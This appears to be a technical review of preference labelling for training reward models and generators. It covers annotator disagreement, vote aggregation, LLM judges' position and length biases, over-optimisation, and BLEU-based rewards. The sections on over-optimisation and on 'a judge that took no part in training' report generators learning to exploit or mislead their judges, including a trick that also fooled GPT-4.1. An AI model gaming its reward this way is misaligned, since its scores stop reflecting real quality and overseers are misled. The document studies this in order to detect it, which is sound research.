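| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
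| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. A HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response described itself as a robust, scalable database and the other displayed a command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

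Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation errors. Their categories make this plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the annotators. The researchers also disagreed with each other about some of the causes (kappa of about 0.59). Sorting disagreements by cause also can't show whether someone who preferred the short necklace answer would prefer it again a week later.

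### Reward models on split pairs

The same team trained reward models on each dataset, using either majority labels or every individual label. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when each response had an annotator who strongly preferred it, and 0.86 when most annotators saw a tie. A generator trained on these scores would learn to favor the majority's choice almost as strongly when annotators split as when they agreed. Training on every label generally reduced the gaps but didn't help the models tell split pairs from agreed ones.

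A *distributional reward model* predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance. A difference of up to 0.5 between rewards drawn for two responses counts as a tie, up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training fits the probability of each label to the share of annotators who chose it. Another version predicts the share of annotators who would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and treats the response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

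The researchers used AUROC to test whether the models could identify strongly split pairs. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a random split pair as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 0.489 | 0.458 |
| Best distributional model | 0.648 | 0.615 |

The gain is about 0.16 on each dataset. Accuracy at picking the preferred response hardly changed on MultiPref and fell by about two points for the best HelpSteer2 detector. The distributional models are still weak detectors, since an AUROC of 0.648 means they get about one comparison in three wrong. But they could help a team decide which pairs to send to more annotators.

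A mean and a variance may also be too simple to describe the ratings. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined the same two datasets and found that ratings often form separate clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering around an average.

### What happens to a 3–2 vote

Suppose that three annotators prefer candidate A and two prefer candidate B. The team has several ways to use the five labels:

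| Method | What the training signal becomes |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins, exactly as in a 5–0 vote |
| Keep every label | A should win 60% of the time |
| Filter by agreement | Nothing, if the team requires more than 60% agreement |
| Weight by agreement | A wins, but the pair counts for less |
| Predict a distribution | Overlapping ranges of reward, with A ahead 60% of the time |
| Train several reward models | Models with 60% of the total weight prefer A |
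| Model groups or individuals | A for the people who chose A, B for the people who chose B |

**Majority vote or every label.** With a majority label, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as d, A's lead in score, grows, so training has no reason to stop at a small lead. With every label included, the average loss is

−0.6 × ln sigmoid(d) − 0.4 × ln sigmoid(−d)

When 60% of annotators prefer one output and the model is trained on that 60/40 split, the logistic loss is lowest when the preferred output scores ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the other. At the start, when the two scores are equal, training on the split pushes them apart a fifth as hard as training on the majority label does.

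A modest difference in reward can still produce a generator that almost always gives the answer most annotators prefer. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the two answers start out equally probable, and β is 0.1, the ideal DPO model makes A 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, times as probable as B. Between the two answers, it would choose A about 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would choose A 60% of the time, but it would also learn less from pairs on which everyone agrees.

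**Weighting.** Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object to treating a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote, and propose estimating how reliable each annotator is. Their method alternates between inferring the true label of each pair and estimating how often each annotator gives the true label. This can reverse a majority. If the three people who chose A are right 60% of the time, the two who chose B are right 90% of the time, and A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

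(0.6 ÷ 0.4)³ × (0.1 ÷ 0.9)² = 0.04

so B is very probably better. The method then weights each pair in the DPO loss:

weight = ½ × (tanh(s ÷ λ) + 1)

Here s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and λ controls how quickly the weight rises with s. For a 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators, s is 0.03. With λ at 0.5, the pair gets a weight of 0.53, compared with 0.98 for a 5–0 vote. Since s can't be negative, no pair's weight falls below 0.5, which is a fairly mild penalty for an almost even split.

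Huang and colleagues report that the method gets better results than standard ones. But it infers reliability largely from agreement with other annotators, so someone who carefully and consistently prefers short answers will look unreliable in a group that likes long ones.

A Bradley–Terry model represents a 3–2 vote as a small lead in reward, whether the two answers are nearly identical or very different and divisive. A model that also estimates the variance of each answer's reward could separate these cases, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise labels alone don't determine the variances. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted votes. For example, if rewards follow normal distributions, answer A wins 60% of the time when its mean lead is 0.25 and the standard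 deviation of the difference is 1, and also when they are 2.5 and 10.

One solution is to add two rough labels to each response, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. The probabilities of passing the two thresholds give two equations, which can be solved for the mean and the standard deviation.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models so that the share scoring one answer above another matches the share of annotators who preferred it. They train each new model mainly on the pairs where the existing set's split is furthest from the annotators' split. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which label. A team can then train a generator on each reward model and show users several answers, let them choose a generator, or pick a generator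 at random in proportion to its weight.

On four datasets, groups of two to four models matched the vote shares more closely than any single model could if it always picked one side. This is an easy standard to beat, because such a model has a squared error of at least 0.16 on every pair where annotators split 60–40. A single Bradley–Terry model could predict 60% and have no error. The stronger argument for using several models is that each can train a generator with a consistent point of view.

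*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes models that represent the text and the annotator as lists of numbers and predict each person's label from the two. These models can work with thousands of annotators who each label only a few items. But predicting individuals' labels is difficult. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models examples of one evaluator's past judgements. With eight examples, the models matched that evaluator's labels about 50% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness, about 4 points better than a control that mismatched examples and evaluators. The majority label of three annotators matched individuals' labels 77% to 80% of the time, but that majority included the individual's own vote.

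Groups are easier to model, but they leave much of the disagreement unexplained. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Models trained on women's ratings produced text that scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity, out of 100, than models trained on men's. But alpha for toxicity was only 0.38 within each group, so women also disagreed widely with one another, as did men.

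### Whether keeping disagreement helps

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) tested filtering on the TL;DR labels. Some pairs had many votes, including one split 11–11 and another 22–0. The study trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a spread of agreement levels, and a random selection.

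The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on held-out pairs, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. They also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
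| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on those pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. This is a reason not to filter strictly for agreement, but it doesn't show that pairs with a range of agreement levels are better than a random sample, which did better on two of the four qualities. When they used these reward models to train a small summariser, they evaluated it only with ROUGE.

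Ali and colleagues report a larger benefit from keeping disagreement. They trained models with DPO to produce less toxic text, and combined the ratings of each response in five ways:

| Treatment of ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | 0.039 |

The sizes of the training sets probably explain some of this. Annotators gave different ratings to about 85% of responses, so the unanimous set would have had only around 260 responses, compared with 5,475 individual ratings in the full set. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both give one label per response. It did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the advantage may come from using the whole scale rather than from preserving minority views. Lower toxicity also isn't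 the same as representing annotators accurately.

The comparison by Fang and colleagues is closer to the choice facing a team with pairwise votes. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on vote shares and on majority labels, and tested them on RewardBench. Majority labels gave higher accuracy with MultiPref data (75.9% versus 71.7%), but vote shares did better with HelpSteer3 data (79.4% versus 77.7%), so vote shares don't reliably improve accuracy. However, when the researchers used the MultiPref reward models to train a generator with PPO, results soon deteriorated for two of them, including the one trained on majority labels, as the generator exploited their errors.

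Their own method reached 78% to 82% with MultiPref and 80% to 84% with HelpSteer3. It used extra quality labels from an existing reward model or LLM judges. Without those labels, a model with variances did about as well as Bradley–Terry, so much of the gain may come from the additional supervision rather than from modelling disagreement.

### Noise or taste

Disagreement between annotators may be noise, meaning that some of them made mistakes and all would prefer the same candidate after enough careful thought. It may also reflect differences in taste, which would remain however carefully they thought. The rate of disagreement can't show which is the cause, because noise alone can produce a lot of it.

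*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some idea of how much. Ten people judged 75 pairs of responses to their own questions, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, or 74% when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. Ignoring ties, we would expect 68% if each person picked their usual favourite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Four people with identical tastes and this much noise would fail to be unanimous on 59% of pairs. MultiPref's 39% is therefore not by itself evidence that tastes differ, although the retest was very small.

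Ratings can also be unstable when there is little to judge. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two equivalent requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had formed one on the spot in 32%. Because the sample included only inconsistent ratings, these percentages don't show how common such ratings are overall.

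This noise does not necessarily average out. On a set of harmful prompts, the more consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the less consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly an artifact, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 will automatically look consistent.

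There is also good evidence that some disagreement reflects taste. In Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study, people who compared pairs agreed with themselves far more than with each other. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analysed survey answers that people gave on two occasions. With the average answer to each question removed, about 61% of the remaining variation came from stable differences between people and 39% from noise. The proportions may differ for model outputs, but stable differences are not negligible.

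Some annotators disagree because they find several responses acceptable, not because of mistakes or firm differences in taste. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses was acceptable. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing one winner would discard an acceptable answer. The researchers attribute this to different cultural and historical viewpoints. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two with majority support. The result shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it doesn't establish the reason.

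Disagreement caused by unclear instructions can also look like a difference in taste. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each will label consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the problem.

### Deciding whether to buy more labels

More votes help most when annotators disagree because of random errors. If five people share the same taste and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. If annotators disagree because their tastes differ, more votes measure the split more precisely but don't move it towards 100%. For a 60% share, the 95% interval is roughly plus or minus 43 points with 5 votes and 14 points with 50. The team then has to decide whose preferences should count, and may need to recruit annotators who resemble its users. If the instructions are unclear,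 the team should rewrite them before paying for more labels.

A team can find out whether disagreement comes from noise or from stable differences by asking five people to label the same 200 pairs and then relabel 50 of them a week or two later. If people agree with their own earlier labels only about as often as with each other's, the disagreement is mostly noise. If they agree with their own much more often, the differences are stable, and the team should ask for written reasons to see whether people want different things or have understood the task differently. At a dollar per label, the labeling costs $1,250.

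Until the team knows the answer, training on vote shares is a sensible default, because it doesn't treat a 3–2 vote as certain and needs no new type of model. The team should also store every individual label with an anonymous annotator number, because it can't recover those labels later if it keeps only the majority vote.

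## Using a model in place of human labellers, and checking the result

A generator writes new candidates much faster than people can judge them. A seven-match tournament for each of the roughly 123,000 TL;DR posts takes about 860,000 human judgements. At a dollar each, one round would cost $860,000, and a team would need another round once training had changed the generator. Most teams therefore collect a limited number of human labels and have a reward model or an LLM judge rank the new candidates.

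Like ROUGE, and unlike human labellers, a model judge can rank any set of candidates at any time, but it makes errors of its own. ROUGE makes errors too, though anyone can work them out from its formula. Finding a judge's errors requires testing, and they can change with the prompt, the order of the candidates or the version of the judge.

### BRIO with a language model's rankings

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, came close to swapping one ranking signal for the other and leaving the rest alone. They first trained BART on about 10,000 summaries by GPT-3.5. BART then wrote eight candidates for each of a small set of news articles, between 100 and 1,000 depending on the experiment. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 read the eight, wrote an explanation and ranked them. The ranking took the place of ROUGE in BRIO's loss:

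sum over all pairs with i < j of max(0, ln P(j) − ln P(i) + ln(2 × (j − i)))

The loss requires each candidate to be at least twice as probable as the next one down, and the first to be 14 times as probable as the eighth. As in BRIO, the researchers also continued training on a target text, but they used a language model's summary instead of the news site's highlights. For comparison, they trained another copy of BART in the ordinary way on GPT-4's summaries, at a similar cost in calls to the language model.

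The researchers themselves then compared summaries of 50 articles, counting a tie as a win for both sides. BART trained on GPT-4's rankings beat BART trained on GPT-4's summaries by 39 to 17. The gain almost disappeared when each model was compared with GPT-3.5 instead. GPT-3.5 won or tied on 49 articles against the original BART, 35 against the version trained on GPT-4's summaries, and 33 against the version trained on GPT-4's rankings. Most of the progress towards GPT-3.5 therefore came from training on better summaries, and only the direct comparison gives good evidence that the rankings helped further.

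As a judge, GPT-3.5 rated the summaries of both ranking-trained models above its own. The human experts preferred GPT-3.5's summaries to those of the model trained on GPT-4's rankings. GPT-4's overall verdict on this comparison matched the experts', but on individual pairs it agreed with the expert majority only slightly more often than chance (0.105 on a chance-corrected scale). Agreement was lower for a single crowdworker (0.062) and higher for the majority of three crowdworkers (0.166).

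These low figures are weaker evidence about GPT-4 than they seem, because the experts barely agreed with each other. They gave the same verdict 55% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.044, so no judge could closely match the whole panel.

GPT-4's position bias is harder to excuse. When the researchers swapped the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference on 51% of pairs, about as often as if it had chosen at random. It chose whichever summary came second 74% of the time. These figures imply that about 96% of the reversals favoured the second position, so the order of the summaries determined GPT-4's choice on about half the pairs.

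### How reliable newer judges are

The best judges have since improved a great deal. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models and measured, for some of them, how often swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict. They used MT-Bench, which has human preferences between chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The agreement columns leave out pairs that people called ties.

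| Judge | Verdict changes after a swap, MT-Bench | Verdict changes after a swap, JudgeBench | Agreement, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 81.0% | 64.5% |

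The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Newer judges are much better than older ones at spotting the correct answer, but they agree with human preferences hardly any more often. Disagreement among people may limit how high this agreement can go. The researchers switched off or restricted the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may understate what some of them can do.

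Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't explain all of it, because if two raters agreed by chance a third of the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. More likely, the agreement rate leaves out human ties while kappa includes them, in which case the judges mostly fail to call ties where people do. A team that trains on ties should test for this separately.

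A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the same prompt, yet it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Repeating a prompt therefore doesn't test for position bias. Conversely, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges with no measurable position bias changed some verdicts on identical prompts.

Other recent tests are less encouraging than the top rows of the table. In *mimeo* (2026), a small study, Claude Opus 5 and a version of GPT-5.6 kept their verdicts after a swap on 54% to 88% of pairs, depending on the question. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Claude Opus 4.8 kept its verdict at least 80% of the time when comparing research ideas for novelty or feasibility, but only 72% to 76% for significance and clarity. Both studies allowed ties, so a change from a win to a tie counts as a changed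 verdict. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second response more than 60% of the time, although people, who saw the responses in random order, split evenly. At least a fifth of the model's verdicts must therefore have depended on position.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain part of this variation. They had six models compare school texts that teachers had already ranked for ease of reading. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of pairs far apart in the teachers' ranking and on 66% of close pairs. Consistency on close pairs was a poor predictor of how well a judge recovered the teachers' ranking. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs but recovered the ranking about as well as GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78%.

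Brocai and Becker conclude that position bias matters less than people think, because it mostly turns close pairs into ties. This is true for ranking 200 texts of widely varying quality. It is less reassuring for training, where the candidates come from one model and most pairs are close. A rank loss also requires the same margin for a close pair as for a clear one, so a verdict that depends on position affects the generator as much as a sound one.

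The standard remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if its preference changes. This doubles the number of calls. If the judge ranks a whole list, the team can shuffle the list several times and average the ranks. The worst choice is a fixed order that depends on a property of the candidates. If they always appear from most to least probable, a judge that favours late positions will train the generator to lower the probability of its most probable outputs.

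### SCURank and the return to a computed score

When a model ranks a whole list in one prompt, the result is especially sensitive to the order of the items. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rank nine summaries of each of 1,000 news articles, using the prompt Liu and colleagues introduced for BRIO. Over five runs with the summaries in the same order, the rankings agreed with an alpha of 0.964. When the researchers shuffled the summaries before each run, alpha fell to 0.03, so the near-perfect consistency in the first test came almost entirely from the fixed order.

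Their alternative has the language model extract facts and leaves the ranking to a formula:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits each summary into *content units*, short statements that each give one fact.
2. A program groups units from all the summaries by meaning.
3. Each unit scores the size of its group, so a fact that many summaries mention counts for more.
4. The program adds up a summary's unit scores and divides by the square root of its length.

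score = (sum of the group sizes of its units) ÷ √(number of tokens)

Suppose a summary of 49 tokens has three units, from groups of 9, 7 and 5. It scores 21 ÷ 7, or 3.0. A summary of 100 tokens has the same three units and two more, each from a group of 2, so it scores 25 ÷ 10, or 2.5. Without the length penalty, the longer summary would win, 25 to 21.

The order of the summaries can't affect this score, and alpha over five runs was 0.846. When Wang and colleagues trained BART with BRIO's loss on each ranking, people preferred the SCURank version on 40% of 30 XSum articles, preferred the other on 20% and called the rest ties. The SCURank version also won on CNN/DailyMail. SCURank's advantage was smaller when measured by overlap with new human-written references. On XSum, ROUGE-1 was 45.4 with SCURank and 45.3 with ordinary training on the language models' summaries without ranking, but only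 44.2 with GPT-4o-mini's unstable rankings.

Like ROUGE, SCURank scores summaries by overlap, but it compares the candidates with one another, as BRIDO does, and needs no reference. It shares BRIDO's weakness of rewarding an error that most of the summaries repeat. It could also group a false statement with the true one if they differ by a single word, such as "approved" for "rejected". A judge that reads the article can catch both kinds of error. Wang and colleagues compared SCURank with a small 2024 model, so a stronger judge's rankings may be stable enough to use.

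### Combining human and model labels

People can improve a model's labels without writing most of them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares several ways of cleaning public preference data before training a reward model on it. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Filtering it with human labels raised the score by 2.3 points. Adding similar human-labelled pairs to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over filtering with the models alone.

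The human labels were valuable largely because of the help the annotators had. In a separate test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. When annotators also had a model-written description of the task and of what a good response needs, their labels raised it to 72.1. With search engines and language models to check facts and run code, their labels raised it to 74.2. The annotators still had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers used different pairs for each condition, which alone could shift scores by up to 0.6 points, so only the last gain is clearly real.

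The project then applied the method to 40 million pairs, more than any group of annotators could label, and kept 26 million. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs to an earlier version of the dataset had brought no improvement. The language models that did the labelling were older than the best judges in Norman and colleagues' test, so the gap between human and model labels may now be smaller. It still makes sense for people to label a small set carefully and for the model to use that set as a guide for the rest.

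### Quality against the amount of optimisation

Even an accurate judge can become unreliable once a generator is trained on its scores, a problem called *reward over-optimisation*. The generator learns to write whatever scores well, including outputs the judge scores too highly, and these become more common as training continues.

Stiennon and colleagues showed on TL;DR that too much optimisation against a reward model can make summaries worse. They trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, each with a different penalty for moving away from the starting model. People then compared each model's summaries with the references. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, people liked them less and less while the reward model predicted further improvement. At the far end, its predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences, meaning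 that higher predicted quality went with lower actual quality.

Collecting human labels at every point on such a curve is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) instead used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of people, and trained others on its labels. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in quality = d × (a − b × ln d)

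Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), where the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at a divergence of about 20, and by about 148 the model is no better than when it started. A penalty on divergence did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it can't replace finding the peak.

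DPO follows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on TL;DR with DPO, SLiC's loss and a third method, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate against the references rose and then fell for all three methods, although it fell little for the largest model trained with IPO. Models with a weak penalty often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ordering the labelled pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries, so a team that watches only its training statistics will miss the peak.

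The problem persists with newer ranking signals. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on medical questions with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring each answer. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the score used in training kept rising to 72%. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward's accuracy among the best outputs matters, not its overall accuracy. A judge that reliably rejects bad answers but can't rank good ones could pass an ordinary agreement test and still mislead training.

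A team can check the judge by saving the model at several points during training and having people compare each version with the starting model. Five versions with 200 comparisons each would cost about $1,000 at a dollar per label. If the judge's scores keep rising after the human win rate has levelled off or fallen, the team should go back to an earlier version. Differences of a few points between versions may be due to chance, so the team should confirm its choice on new inputs.

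### Separating quality from length

Length is the easiest feature for a generator to exploit. To test their reward model for length bias, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%). This overall figure hid a bias towards longer summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

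Norman and colleagues suggest that length bias is now a minor problem. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is surprisingly low, since even a fair judge should show some correlation if better answers tend to be longer. The result also comes from a single prompt, so a team should repeat the test with its own prompt.

A *length-controlled win rate* estimates how often a model would win if its outputs were as long as its opponent's. One way to calculate it is to fit this formula to the individual comparisons:

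log-odds of winning = q + k × ln(model's length ÷ opponent's length)

The constant k measures how much length helps, and q is the log-odds of winning when the lengths are equal. Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons with outputs 1.5 times as long as its opponent's, and k is 1. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, and length accounts for ln 1.5, or 0.41. That leaves a q of 0.44, which corresponds to a win rate of 61%. Stiennon and colleagues found that differences in length explained about a third of the gap between their large preference-trained and supervised models. SLiC-HF's outputs are also longer, so its results need the same correction.

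The length-corrected figure is not necessarily the true one, because a longer summary may win by covering more of the post, and the correction removes that deserved advantage along with the undeserved one. It is best to report the corrected and uncorrected figures together with the average lengths. Controlling length during training doesn't prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate still rose and then fell, so the model must have been exploiting something else as well.

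### A judge that took no part in training

If the same model supplies the ranking signal and the final evaluation, a high win rate may only show that the generator has learned that model's biases. One safeguard is to evaluate with a different judge.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can replace human labellers. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges on its labels. Some judges answered directly, while others reasoned step by step first. They then trained generators against each small judge and scored the generators' outputs with the large model.

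With judges that answered directly, the training reward kept rising while scores from the separate gold-standard judge began to fall, which exposed the problem. With judges that reasoned, the gold-standard scores rose too, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the generators had learned to mislead the judges instead of answering well. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. On a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

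A second language model does not provide an independent check on a model's labels. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, three LLM judges agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, the figures were about 64% and 82%. Judges with similar preferences are likely to miss the same errors, so a second judge can reveal a problem, but its approval is weak evidence that the labels are sound.

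*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, across 14 text-labelling studies, recent language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But nobody had optimised those texts to score highly with a language model, so the result can't show how well a model will judge outputs that training has selected for their high scores.

Fresh human comparisons are the best way to check whether the newly trained model has improved. The team should use inputs that played no part in training, hide which model wrote which output, and randomise the order. A few hundred comparisons with the previous model are enough to detect a large change. If the annotators also compare pairs of outputs from the new model, their verdicts show whether the judge still agrees with people on the kind of text it will rank next. Someone on the team should also read a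 sample of the highest-scoring outputs, because a reader can often spot a trick that earns high scores but doesn't show up in an average.

### Why ROUGE should fall

A team that makes this switch will probably see its ROUGE scores drop, because preference labels don't reward resemblance to a reference the way ordinary training does. In the BRIO experiment with GPT-4's rankings, BART scored 63.2 on ROUGE-1 against GPT-4's own summaries after ordinary training on such summaries, and 58.7 after training on the rankings. The experts preferred the lower-scoring model by 39 to 17. Whether the score fell depended on whose summaries served as references. Against GPT-3.5's summaries, the same change in training raised ROUGE-1 from 62.1 to 62.8.

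Length can also lower the score. ROUGE-1 F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts. If the reference has 24 words, a 24-word summary that shares 8 of them scores 16 ÷ 48, or 0.33. A 38-word summary that shares 10 scores 20 ÷ 62, or 0.32, even though it covers more of the reference.

A fall in ROUGE therefore doesn't show whether the model has got better or worse, since a generator can move away from the references either by improving or by exploiting its judge. ROUGE is still a quick way to detect a sudden change. A drift down of a point or two is little cause for concern if people prefer the new outputs. If the score collapses between one saved version and the next, someone should read the outputs before training continues.

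## Bringing references back into the preference signal

A team that switches to preference labels can still use its references. Since 2025 several groups have put references back into the ranking signal, though usually a strong language model writes them instead of a person. Some score candidates by their overlap with the reference, as BRIO did. Others show the reference to an LLM judge or turn it into a checklist.

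### BLEU with model-written references

Chang and colleagues tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, excluding pairs that users had rated as ties. The Arena has no reference answers, so they had several language models write them.

| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5 0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
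| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. The table uses the figure from the section that describes the experiment.)

With 900 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU clearly beats the length rule, by 9 points, but its deficit against the reward models is small and uncertain. BLEU did far better here than ROUGE did on TL;DR, where ROUGE barely matched the length rule. But each Arena pair comes from two different chatbots, most of them much weaker than the models that wrote the references, so a team shouldn't expect 74% on candidates from a single model.

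A reference's length matters as well as its quality. Gemini's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, and Claude's about 1.6 times. Across the reference models, BLEU's agreement with users fell as the difference in length grew (a correlation of −0.78). A team that generates references should request them at the length it wants its own model to write.

On a larger set of about 18,000 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. If the reference answer is "x = 1/2", BLEU gives a candidate no credit for answering "x = 0.5", while a wrong candidate can score well by using the same wording as the reference.

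### Training on BLEU

The same team then used BLEU to train three models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). GRPO generates a group of candidates for each input, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. The researchers took the 5,000 prompts on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU from a pool of 50,000. About 45% of the pool's references were human-written, and the rest came from models such as ChatGPT. The table gives the average over four benchmarks of general requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

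| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary training on the references, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU came within 1.3 points of the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama. But as the last row shows, training the model to copy the references did at least as well as BLEU, so much of the gain may come from having good references, however the team uses them. Chang and colleagues note that the two methods work too differently for any comparison to be strictly fair.

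BLEU did have an advantage in factual accuracy. On two sets of questions that need long answers, an automatic fact-checker scored the 7B model trained with BLEU 2.0 and 3.7 points above the one trained with the reward model. The two models were level on a third set.

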